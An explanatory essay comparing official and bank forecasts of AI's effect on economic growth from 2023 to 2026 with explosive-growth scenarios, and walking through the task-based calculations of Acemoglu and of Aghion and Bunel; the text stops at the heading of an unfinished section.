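# Why bank, central bank and IMF forecasts of AI leave out explosive growth

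## What explosive growth means and who makes official forecasts

Since 2023, investment banks, central banks, international institutions and government budget offices have published estimates of artificial intelligence's (AI's) effect on economic growth. Most of the estimates are modest. In October 2026, Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to growth over the next decade. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, includes a scenario in which growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. A smaller group of researchers has argued for some years that AI could raise world economic growth to 30 percent a year.

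Georgieva's number is growth on top of the two or three percent that economies grow anyway, while the other two numbers include that baseline. Subtracting it from them hardly narrows the gap. Understanding the disagreement requires a few terms from growth economics. Two of them, "explosive growth" and "transformative AI", mean different things to different authors.

### The measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, and gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Economists remove the effect of price rises before calculating growth. GDP grows when people work more hours or produce more per hour. Output per hour is called labour productivity.

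Labour productivity can rise because workers get more equipment, or because they and their employers find better ways to use what they have. Total factor productivity (TFP) isolates the second cause. It is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and the usual measure of technical progress. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, sets out the standard bookkeeping, which in simplified form is

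output = TFP × capital^α × labour^(1−α)

where α is capital's share of income, roughly a third, and labour counts skills as well as hours. Nobody observes TFP directly. Statisticians measure everything else in the equation and give the name to whatever growth is left over. Output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and Jones credits 2.0 points of that to TFP, including the extra equipment that better technology made worth buying.

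Forecasts of TFP and forecasts of labour productivity need converting before they can be compared. If TFP rises by 1 percent, new machines earn more, so firms buy more of them. Once capital has grown in step with output, output per hour is up by 1/(1−α) percent, or about 1.5 percent. A forecast of half a point on TFP can therefore be the same as a forecast of three quarters of a point on labour productivity.

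Potential growth is the fastest growth an economy can sustain without rising inflation. Actual growth can exceed it for a while if people spend more, and spending on AI currently adds somewhat to growth in this way. Georgieva describes the current boom in AI investment as a shock to demand, which lifts growth in the short run, and the half point, which comes from saving labour, as a later shock to supply. Spending on a data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if its computers never save any labour.

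A baseline is the central projection an institution publishes, on stated assumptions. A scenario is a what-if path, often published beside a baseline and usually without a probability. The 15 percent path is one of three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, who write that "we attach no probabilities to them". Comparing it with a baseline as if both were predictions is therefore a mistake, but it is still fair to ask why one group of economists thought the path worth modelling and another did not.

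A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, gives electrification and computers as past examples, which made economies permanently richer but did not permanently raise their growth rates. A level effect spread over ten years looks like a lasting rise in growth during that time, so an estimate of half a percentage point of extra growth a year for a decade doesn't show whether growth will stay higher afterward. Some forecasts include both kinds of gain. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, lists one with an 18 percent rise in the level of output over ten years plus a sustained increase of one percentage point in the growth rate.

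### Where the 30 percent threshold comes from

Explosive growth is growth of world output of about 30 percent a year or more. The number comes from Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson checked the work of his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had defined transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to 20 to 30 percent a year and had put the chance of it by 2050 at about half. Her estimate had to be wrong if economists had strong grounds for expecting 3 percent growth until 2100, but Davidson concluded that they did not.

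*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a plain-language companion, explains the choice of 30 percent. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and 30 percent is ten times that. At that rate, output would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Electrification took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950; at ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years. The factor of ten also fits a historical pattern. In the data Davidson used, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

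The 30 percent threshold is a round number chosen for a purpose. It has no special significance in growth theory, and 25 percent would have served nearly as well. Davidson treated such growth as a possibility rather than a prediction, putting the probability that AI would drive it this century at 10 percent or more.

The threshold applies to the whole world, so it is harder to reach than it may sound. If a country producing a quarter of world output grew by 30 percent while everyone else grew by 3, world output would rise by only about 10 percent. Most of the dramatic economic models show sustained growth of about 10 to 30 percent a year in a rich economy, for which "very fast growth" is a more useful label. This range includes the 15 percent path and an 18 percent path that Cunningham reports from work by Korinek and Suh, neither of which is explosive by Davidson's standard.

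Economists also use "explosive" in a mathematical sense, which causes confusion. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use the word for superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish two types. In a "Type I" growth explosion the growth rate rises without limit over time, while in a "Type II" explosion it rises so fast that output becomes infinite at a finite date. They note that infinite output is physically impossible, so the question is whether an economy could follow such a curve for a while before land, energy or something else ran short.

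An economy can meet one sense of explosive growth without meeting the other. If it grew by exactly 30 percent every year, it would pass Davidson's threshold without accelerating. An economy whose growth rate rose by a tenth of a point each year, from 2 percent to 3 percent over a decade, would be accelerating but still be far below the threshold. The threshold matters more for judging official forecasts because institutions publish growth rates for particular years. The other sense is more clearly called "accelerating growth".

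"Transformative AI" also needs a careful definition. Cotra's definition requires AI to bring growth of 20 to 30 percent a year, so asking whether transformative AI would bring such growth is pointless. In a later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) define it by mechanism, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. A definition closer to ordinary speech is AI that can do most of the work people now do, including research, and has economic effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year. This definition requires a break with the past but leaves open how fast the economy would grow.

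### What the rates add up to

Because growth compounds, the difference between a modest forecast and an explosive one is larger than it looks from the annual rates. The table starts from a 2 percent trend, which is close to the long-run US growth rate per person.

| Growth a year | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Compared with the 2 percent path | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.22 | – | 35 years |
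| 2.5 percent | 1.28 | 5 percent higher | 28 years |
| 3.5 percent | 1.41 | 16 percent higher | 20 years |
| 10 percent | 2.59 | 2.1 times as high | 7.3 years |
| 15 percent | 4.05 | 3.3 times as high | 5.0 years |
| 30 percent | 13.79 | 11.3 times as high | 2.6 years |

An extra half point of annual growth, the size of Georgieva's estimate, leaves GDP about 5 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. An extra 1.5 points, towards the optimistic end of what banks have published, leaves it about 16 percent higher. Growth of 30 percent a year multiplies output almost fourteenfold over the same ten years. By Jones's figures, GDP per person in the United States rose nearly 17-fold between 1870 and 2014. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would multiply its output by that much in under eleven years.

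Comparisons can also mislead when one percentage is a yearly rate and the other is a total. Shenk sets the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71 percent against the 18 percent path and calls the difference 25-fold. But Acemoglu's figure is the total productivity gain over ten years, while the 18 percent is a yearly rate. The gap between the yearly rates is about 250-fold.

### How fast rich countries have grown

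American GDP per person grew by an average of 2.03 percent a year from 1870 to 2007. Jones finds little variation within that period, with growth averaging 1.76 percent before 1929 and 2.23 percent after. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in those years, but none of them shows up as a lasting jump in the growth rate.

Other rich economies have had faster spells. The economic historian Angus Maddison (2001), in *The World Economy*, estimated growth of total GDP by region, in percent a year:

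| | 1820–70 | 1870–1913 | 1913–50 | 1950–73 | 1973–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 1.65 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 4.81 | 2.11 |
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 4.33 | 3.92 | 2.81 | 4.03 | 2.98 |
| Japan | 0.41 | 2.44 | 2.21 | 9.29 | 2.97 |
| World | 0.93 | 2.11 | 1.85 | 4.91 | 3.01 |

Japan's growth of 9.29 percent a year is the outlier, and it multiplied the country's output almost eightfold in 23 years. But Japan's income per head in 1950 was only about a fifth of that in the United States and the countries grouped with it in the table, so Japanese firms could adopt machines and methods that already existed elsewhere. China had the same advantage. Tooze, in *Chartbook 450 Modern growth surges*, quotes the economist Branko Milanović's figure of 8.1 percent a year per head from 1978 to 2022, which Milanović considers unprecedented for so many people over so long.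 The 4.33 percent in the second row came largely from population growth of 2.87 percent a year.

Countries already at the technological frontier cannot grow by copying more advanced ones, and none has sustained growth near 10 percent for decades. Their recent growth has been slow even by their own standards. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put average labour productivity growth in the G7 economies at 0.6 percent a year for 2014 to 2023, in a report quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). If an extra half point of growth came through as labour productivity in those seven countries, it would nearly double the recent pace, so the official estimates are modest only when compared with the explosive ones.

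Over a longer period, growth has accelerated rather than held steady. World output grew by 0.15 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 on Maddison's estimates, and by 0.32 percent between 1500 and 1820. Somebody extrapolating in 1800 from the previous eight centuries would have missed the much faster growth that followed. Davidson gives some weight to both records, relying more on the steady modern one for the near future, because its data are better and more recent, and more on the accelerating one over longer spans. That seems right, so the past century and a half is decent evidence about the next five years and weaker evidence about the next fifty. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts from the same 150 years of 2 percent growth and still calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up.

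### Who makes the forecasts

Most official forecasts are made because somebody needs a number by a certain date. Shenk points out that governments keep writing budgets and setting pension obligations while economists argue, and that each decision is an implicit bet on some path of growth.

Central banks, such as the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, set interest rates to keep inflation low. Their staff prepare forecasts for the committees that vote on rates, usually looking two or three years ahead, which is roughly how long a change in rates takes to affect prices. AI affects these decisions mainly through potential growth. Faster growth is no reason to raise rates if the economy can produce more, but it may be if AI has only raised spending so far.

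Budget offices look further ahead. The Congressional Budget Office gives the US Congress a ten-year projection of spending, revenue and debt under current law, and longer projections of about thirty years. The Office for Budget Responsibility does similar work in Britain, with a main forecast of five years. Small changes in productivity matter a great deal to both offices, because an economy that is 5 percent larger has a correspondingly larger tax base to support its debt.

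The IMF advises almost every government in the world and lends to countries that cannot meet their international payments. Its *World Economic Outlook* projects each country's growth for about five years, and the Fund relies on projections of this kind to judge whether a country can service its debts. The World Bank lends to poorer countries for development and forecasts growth about two years ahead, focusing mostly on those countries. The OECD compares its members' policies and advises them, but does not lend. It publishes short-term forecasts and separate projections that extend decades ahead.

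Investment banks' economists use much the same models and data as official forecasters, and newspapers report their numbers together with the IMF's, though the banks are not official bodies. The banks write for clients, mostly fund managers and companies, who want to know how interest rates, profits and share prices will change over the next few quarters. They also occasionally publish long reports on a single theme, with horizons of ten years or more.

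Ten-year estimates of AI's effects look further ahead than central bank and IMF forecasts do, so they tend to appear in research papers, speeches and special reports instead. Georgieva's half point, for example, was an order-of-magnitude estimate for a decade and came in an article on the IMF's blog. The IMF's regular forecast covers only five years.

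## What banks, central banks and international institutions estimated from 2023 to 2026

### Goldman Sachs in 2023

On 26 March 2023, the American investment bank Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. In it, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. This would roughly double the recent growth rate of about 1.5 percent a year. They also estimated that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion.

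The 1.5 points are an addition to yearly growth in one country, while the 7 percent is the total by which annual world output would be higher once the gains had come through. Goldman's economists called this an increase in "annual global GDP", which is easy to misread as growth of 7 percent a year. Spread over a decade, 7 percent comes to only about 0.7 points of extra growth a year.

The difference in units explains only part of the gap. Hatzius and colleagues also estimated a gain of 1.4 points a year across all the countries they covered, which compounds to about 15 percent over ten years, twice their total for the world. They did not explain the discrepancy. Some of it may come from countries they did not cover, and some from emerging economies, where they expected the gains to arrive later. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, published later that year, gave a long-run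 gain to world GDP of as much as 15 percent. That matches the compounded figure, so it is the better number to compare with the 1.5 points.

The estimate varied widely with its assumptions. The gain was 0.3 points a year if AI could do only simple work, such as skimming a short article for its main point, and 2.9 points if it could do work as hard as analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital. Spreading the benefits over 30 years instead of ten cut the original estimate to about half a point.

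Goldman's estimated productivity gain of 1.5 points a year had no fixed start date. The ten years would begin once about half of businesses had adopted generative AI, a stage that Goldman estimated the electric motor and the personal computer each took about 20 years to reach. The productivity booms that followed also added about 1.5 points a year, so Goldman's central case amounted to a repeat of those booms. Hatzius and colleagues considered all this too uncertain to include in the bank's baseline forecasts, which they left unchanged.

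Seven months later the bank included AI in its forecasts, but with a much smaller effect. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reports that the bank expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, when total growth would be 2.3 percent instead of 1.9 percent. If the boost rises evenly between those dates, the American economy would be about 2 percent larger in 2034 than it would be without AI. Goldman Sachs added 0.3 points by 2034 for other rich countries and 0.2 points for the more advanced emerging economies.

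The bank's economists kept their estimate of 1.5 points, which appears in the same publication, but gave two reasons for not adding all of it to the forecast. Their forecasts already assumed continuing technical progress, much of it from computers and software, so adding AI's full contribution would count some progress twice. Underlying productivity growth was also slowing, as it tends to when countries develop. Slow adoption lowered the forecast further, because the ten years of faster growth would barely have begun by 2034.

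The double-counting argument is sound if AI is the next in a line of technologies that have together kept growth near 2 percent, but weaker if AI departs from that pattern. Goldman's economists recognized this, noting that productivity growth tends to slow except during rare "regime shifts" such as the industrial revolutions, and that some people expected AI to bring another. They called the more extreme predictions "very premature", mainly because of the known limitations of the AI models of 2023.

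### The OECD's estimates of 2024 and 2025

The OECD's economists started from much the same kind of evidence as Goldman's but reached smaller estimates. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), an OECD working paper, puts the gain from AI at 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year, which it converts to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Shenk contrasts Goldman's 1.5 points with OECD models that "barely break 0.5%", which seems to compare labour productivity with TFP. The top of the OECD's range for labour productivity is 0.9 points, which makes Goldman's estimate less than twice as large, rather than three times.

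A sequel, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), extended the work from the United States to the rest of the G7. For the countries whose industries are most exposed to AI, its three scenarios give 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year over ten years. The upper end had risen by almost half since 2024. The OECD's economists had updated their projections of how quickly firms would adopt AI and made the countries' figures for current adoption comparable.

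The 1.3-point estimate assumes that AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and that its capabilities expand, according to an OECD passage that Conversable Economist quotes. With slow adoption, the gain is 0.2 to 0.4 points. An extra 1.3 percentage points of growth would add about $416 billion to the roughly $32 trillion US economy after one year.

### The estimates of 2026

In the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (June 2026), Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm summarised the studies they had found, most of which were about the United States and other rich countries. The lowest estimate, from Acemoglu, was 0.07 points of TFP growth a year. The highest, about 1 point, was Goldman's from 2023. Goldman had estimated 1.5 points of labour productivity growth, which Kose and Stamm converted to TFP by assuming that capital earns a third of income. They took 0.6 points as the middle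 of the range.

Kose and Stamm also listed how much earlier technologies had added to productivity growth. Electrification added about 0.9 points a year and information technology about 0.5 points, each for about 12 years. In total, electrification raised productivity by about 11 percent and information technology by about 6 percent. The middle estimate for AI, 0.6 points a year for ten years, also comes to about 6 percent. By the typical published estimate, then, AI would raise productivity about as much as computers and the internet did, and roughly half as much as electricity. Most of the American studies also treat the gain as a one-time rise in the level of productivity, complete after about a decade.

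In July, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that central banks own and use for research and banking services, published a bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026). *AI and the global economy* reported a median estimate of AI's effect on TFP growth of around 0.5 percentage points a year, within a fairly wide range. The views were their own, not those of the BIS or its member central banks. They thought the size and persistence of the gain highly uncertain, because large improvements on particular tasks need not add up to much for a whole economy. They did see some early signs of an effect: countries that scored higher on a 2023 index of AI readiness had faster labour productivity growth over the following two years. This is weak evidence, since countries ready for AI are likely to differ in many other ways that also help growth.

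Georgieva's estimate of half a percentage point followed in October. It refers to output growth, whereas the BIS median of half a point refers to TFP growth and corresponds to about three quarters of a point of output. Both estimates can be right, because Georgieva was writing about the whole world. Kose and Stamm report that the few studies of poorer countries, including one by Cerutti and colleagues (2025) at the IMF, generally find much lower gains there than in rich ones.

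The OECD's *Economic Outlook* of 4 December estimated that, based on current adoption, AI could raise productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year if people use it more widely and more intensively (reported in Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026). Fewer than one person in ten was using AI every day, and most firms that had adopted it had not yet reorganised their work around it.

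### The figures side by side

The last column of the table converts the central figures into labour productivity growth, in percentage points a year. TFP figures are multiplied by 1.5, following the rule that links the two measures when capital grows in step with output. GDP figures are unchanged, on the assumption that AI does not affect how many hours people work. If AI put many people out of work for a long time, productivity could rise by more than output, and the figures converted from GDP would be too low.

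| Source | Date | What it measures | Period | Central figure | Highest figure | Central figure as labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues, Goldman study | March 2023 | US labour productivity growth | Ten years from wide adoption | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, forecast | October 2023 | US GDP growth | The year 2034 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| *Miracle or Myth?*, OECD | 2024 | TFP growth | Ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
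| *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, OECD | 2025 | Labour productivity growth, most exposed countries | Ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| World Bank, survey of studies | June 2026 | TFP growth, mostly US | About ten years | 0.6 | About 1 | 0.9 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, BIS | July 2026 | TFP growth | – | 0.5 | – | 0.75 |
| Georgieva, IMF | October 2026 | World GDP growth | Next decade | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
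| Xinhua, on the OECD | December 2026 | Productivity growth | – | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6, or 0.3 to 0.9 |

Several rows are hard to compare with the others. Goldman's forecast is for a single year, when its economists thought adoption would still be under way, while most of the others are averages over a decade. The OECD's range of 2025 comes from scenarios with no central case. Its December range is converted in two ways because Xinhua does not specify which kind of productivity the OECD meant. Georgieva's figure is for the world, whereas most of the rest are for rich countries, where the gains should be larger.

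### How the estimates changed

The estimates in the table's last column do not rise over time, even though AI models improved a great deal over these three and a half years. Goldman's 2023 study still has the highest central estimate, and every later estimate is below 1 point, apart from the upper part of the OECD's range for 2025.

Goldman has the longest record, and its main estimate has not changed. In June 2024 its economists defended a total gain of 15 percent against Acemoglu's estimates of 0.7 percent for TFP and 1.1 percent for GDP. They attributed the difference to how much work AI would automate and what workers would do with the time it freed, according to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* (Investing.com). In January 2026, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman were still using 15 percent as their baseline (Fortune, 2026). In March, when asked about AI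 and growth in Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *The Five-Minute Brief* (2026), Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, cited the 1.5 points from the original paper.

In 2023 Goldman's economists assumed that AI could do work up to the fourth of seven levels of difficulty, and so could automate about a quarter of work in the United States. Assuming somewhat more powerful AI raised the estimated gain from 1.5 to 2.4 points a year. Nearly three years later Briggs and Dong again used 25 percent as the share of work hours AI could automate, although AI had improved in the meantime. Keeping the figure may be reasonable, because the 2023 paper was about what generative AI would eventually be able to do, and progress since then might only be bringing the models up to the level it had assumed. But this reasoning no longer holds if AI is expected to go past the fourth level, and by Goldman's own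 figures the estimate is very sensitive to that.

The bank's growth forecast has been just as steady. In October 2023 it expected American GDP to grow by 2.3 percent in 2034. In *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025), Goldman Sachs economist Manuel Abecasis put potential growth at 2.1 percent for the rest of the 2020s and 2.3 percent for the early 2030s. He expected labour productivity growth to rise from 1.7 percent to 1.9 percent between the two periods. Adding the full 1.5 points from the bank's study to the 1.7 percent would have given 3.2 percent, well above the 1.9 percent he forecast.

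The bank's economists did change how they wrote about more powerful AI. In 2023 they had dismissed the extreme predictions as premature. In 2025 Abecasis listed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, among the main upside risks to the forecast. He wrote that it could bring "a large acceleration in productivity growth" and eventually make human input to knowledge work redundant. He did not say how large or how likely the acceleration might be, and the central forecast did not change.

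The top of the OECD's range for labour productivity rose from 0.9 points in 2024 to 1.3 in 2025. The December 2026 range tops out at 0.6, or at 0.9 if the OECD meant TFP, which would make it almost the same as the 2024 range. The drop from 2025 probably reflects different assumptions rather than a new view, although the OECD still chose a low estimate for its flagship forecast. The December range starts from current adoption, whereas the 1.3 points required fast adoption and better AI.

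These economists saw little reason in the productivity statistics to raise their estimates. A year after the Goldman study, Briggs said in a Goldman Sachs interview, *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, that AI had not yet had much effect on productivity growth, and the bank still expected AI to first show up in GDP in 2027. In March 2026 its analysts still found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, though they found gains of about 30 percent in two particular uses, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*. American productivity growth outside farming has risen from about 1.5 percent a year before the pandemic to about 2 percent since. Abecasis thought AI was at least part of the reason in the technology industry, but that it was too early to credit AI with all of the improvement.

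This is not strong evidence against the 2023 estimate, which did not predict an effect by now, but it helps explain why the numbers did not change. Economists who wait for productivity data before revising their estimates will not respond to a new model's abilities until firms have put it to use, and Goldman's history of the electric motor suggests that adoption can take decades.

In 2026 AI also helped to raise short-term growth forecasts, but through spending on it rather than through productivity. Aldasoro and colleagues found that investment, much of it driven by AI spending, was an important driver of upward revisions to 2026 growth forecasts in several countries. The OECD also credited the investment boom when it raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 2.9 to 3.2 percent. This effect can look small after subtracting imported equipment and other offsets. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding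 the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) puts AI's current net contribution to measured American growth at about 0.1 percentage points.

By 2026 the central estimates from the World Bank, BIS and IMF had converged to between 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the World Bank and BIS figures summarise studies that others had already published. If all three institutions relied on the same papers, their estimates are not independent. Such summaries can also lag well behind the technology, since they change only when researchers publish new studies. The highest estimate in the World Bank's survey dates from March 2023.

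### How many of the estimates include very fast growth

None of the eight estimates includes very fast growth, which begins at 10 percent a year. The highest figure in the table is the 2.9 percentage points that Hatzius and colleagues gave for much more powerful AI. Added to the 1.5 percent at which American productivity was then growing, it makes 4.4 percent a year, less than half that threshold. The World Bank also published a scenario it called transformative, in which productivity worldwide grows by about 2.7 percent a year. Abecasis comes closest to acknowledging the possibility of very fast growth, mentioning a risk of a large acceleration but not quantifying it.

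Shenk found published forecasts of AI's contribution to growth that ranged from 0.1 percent to 30 percent a year, with the high ones coming from academic economists and AI researchers. The range Kose and Stamm draw from the literature stops at about 1 percentage point, even though they cite Cunningham on how uncertain AI's effect is, and Cunningham's list of forecasts includes the path on which growth reaches 18 percent a year. They may have left that path out because it is a scenario and they describe their range as a range of estimates. Without it, their range covers only disagreement among people who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies.

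A median has a similar limitation. If nine studies estimate a gain of about half a point and a tenth study estimates 15 points, the median is still about half a point, while the average is close to 2. The BIS figure is therefore a fair guide to what a typical study finds, but it would barely change if a few economists began publishing estimates of explosive growth.

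## How the task-based calculation arrives at a few percent

Many of these estimates come from a task-based calculation. Economists estimate what share of the economy's work AI can help with and how much it saves on that work, then multiply the two. If AI cuts the cost of a tenth of all work by a fifth, the economy gains about 2 percent. Forecasters' results can differ by a factor of ten depending on the numbers they choose, but no plausible choice produces anything near explosive growth.

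### Hulten's theorem

The American economist Charles Hulten supplied the justification in 1978. Hulten's theorem applies to an efficient economy with competitive markets. If one part of such an economy becomes slightly more productive, TFP rises by the size of the improvement multiplied by that part's weight in the economy. For an economy divided into n tasks,

TFP gain ≈ s₁π₁ + s₂π₂ + … + sₙπₙ

where s is a task's share of GDP and π is the proportional saving on its cost. Tasks that AI doesn't touch have a saving of zero and drop out, which leaves

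TFP gain ≈ GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The same bookkeeping then takes fewer resources, which frees up resources worth 0.2 percent of GDP for other uses. In an efficient economy, one more hour of work is worth about the same wherever it goes, so a forecaster doesn't need to work out where the bookkeepers end up or how much extra bookkeeping firms buy now that it is cheaper. Being able to skip these questions is most of the theorem's appeal, but forecasters can do so only when the change is small.

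Hulten weighted each industry by its sales divided by GDP. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) explains that these weights sum to more than one because industries sell to each other, and an improvement in one also lowers costs for its customers. The GDP shares of tasks sum to exactly one, which puts a ceiling on the gain the task version can produce.

### Acemoglu's calculation

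Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the United States over ten years. The paper, printed in 2025, counts the savings from AI taking over some tasks and helping people with others. It leaves out gains from machines getting better at tasks they already do, and it assigns no productivity gain to new tasks.

The calculation starts from an exposure measure, an estimate of how much of the work in each occupation AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Acemoglu took his from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used the language model GPT-4 to estimate what fraction of each of 19,265 tasks AI could do. The task descriptions came from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Acemoglu kept only the tasks for which that fraction was above half, grouped them by occupation and weighted the occupations by their total pay.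 Exposed work came to 20 percent, which he treats as 20 percent of GDP.

AI may be able to do a task and still cost more than the worker. Acemoglu therefore multiplied the 20 percent by 23 percent, an estimate of how much exposed work firms could profitably automate. That leaves tasks that account for 4.6 percent of GDP.

For the savings he used two studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave office workers ChatGPT for short writing tasks such as press releases, and they finished 40 percent faster. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed customer service agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant, and found that those who had it resolved problems about 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent. This is a saving on labour only, and labour accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the industries where the exposed work is, so the saving on total cost is 14.4 percent. Putting it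 together,

TFP gain = (0.20 × 0.23) × (0.27 × 0.535) = 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over the whole decade, which is less than 0.07 points a year. (Labour's share was 0.57 in an earlier draft, which gives the 0.71 percent that Shenk quotes.) If capital grows in step, GDP rises by 1.16 percent, and a large investment boom would bring that to 1.56 percent at most.

Acemoglu considers even 0.66 percent too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where a good result is recognisable, as it is in drafting a press release. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is harder to learn because there is often no clear sign of success, so an AI model has to imitate doctors and will tend to perform like the average one. He assumes AI saves 7 percent of labour on such hard tasks, which he estimates make up a bit over a quarter of exposed work. This lowers the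 total to 0.53 percent.

### How well the inputs hold up

Only one of these inputs, the time savings, comes from experiments on people at work. The exposure share comes from GPT-4's classification of written task descriptions, and the 7 percent is Acemoglu's guess, which he calls speculative.

The 23 percent figure is the weakest. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which examined when a firm would save money by building its own computer vision system. The paper puts the engineering cost at about $1.8 million up front and $243,000 a year after that. In one example, a bakery's five bakers spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera that spotted spoiled food would save the bakery $14,000 a year, too little to cover the cost of the system, so the bakers keep doing the checks. Across American firms, the paper found that automation would be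 cheaper than workers for 23 percent of the wages paid for visual tasks.

Acemoglu describes this as the share that firms can automate within ten years. But Svanberg and colleagues calculated it "at today's costs", so using it for the whole decade means assuming that AI systems never get cheaper to build. Aghion and Bunel (2024) make this objection in *AI and Growth*. They use Svanberg and colleagues' cost scenarios to get a share of about 50 percent after ten years if costs fall by 22 percent a year, the rate at which computing has been getting cheaper. Acemoglu doubts that total costs would fall nearly that fast, since programming and data also cost money, and the share in his own more generous case is only 30 percent.

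A number for cameras may not apply to chatbots. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that the two technologies are similar enough, because fitting a general model to a particular business is expensive in both cases. That is true of some uses, but a lawyer who pays for a chatbot subscription has no engineering project to finance. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the profitable share rose to 49 percent. Acemoglu concedes that carrying the number over is "not an innocuous step" and says he had no other source.

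The 14 percent for customer service also looks low. Aghion and Bunel point out that it was the gain in the first month, and that it settled at 25 percent or more after about three months.

Correcting both numbers raises the estimate to 1.7 percent over ten years. The calculation is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.325 × 0.535, with 50 percent in place of 23 and 25 in place of 14. The result is two and a half times Acemoglu's but still under 0.2 points a year.

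### Ten times as much from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and reached 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs beside his:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20 percent | 60 percent | 3.0 |
| Share of that worth automating | 23 percent | 50 percent | 2.2 |
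| Labour saving | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | about 10 |

None of the differences is extreme on its own, but they all shift the estimate in the same direction, and their effects multiply. Aghion and Bunel got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by using the lowest and highest values they could defend for every input.

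Exposure makes the biggest difference to the result, and Aghion and Bunel's figure of 60 percent is hard to accept. It comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the IMF, who rated occupations by the abilities they require instead of going through tasks. It is probably best read as the share of people whose jobs AI affects substantially, and a job can be exposed even if AI can do only part of it. Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman found that about two-thirds of American jobs had some exposure, but that AI could do only a quarter of the work. Using a quarter instead of 60 percent in Aghion and Bunel's formula cuts their result from 0.68 percentage points a year to about 0.29.

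The World Bank reports that estimates of the share of American tasks AI will make more productive range from 5 to 15 percent after allowing for adoption. Acemoglu's 4.6 percent is at the bottom of that range, and Aghion and Bunel's 30 percent (0.60 × 0.50) is twice the top.

### The versions used by Goldman Sachs and the OECD

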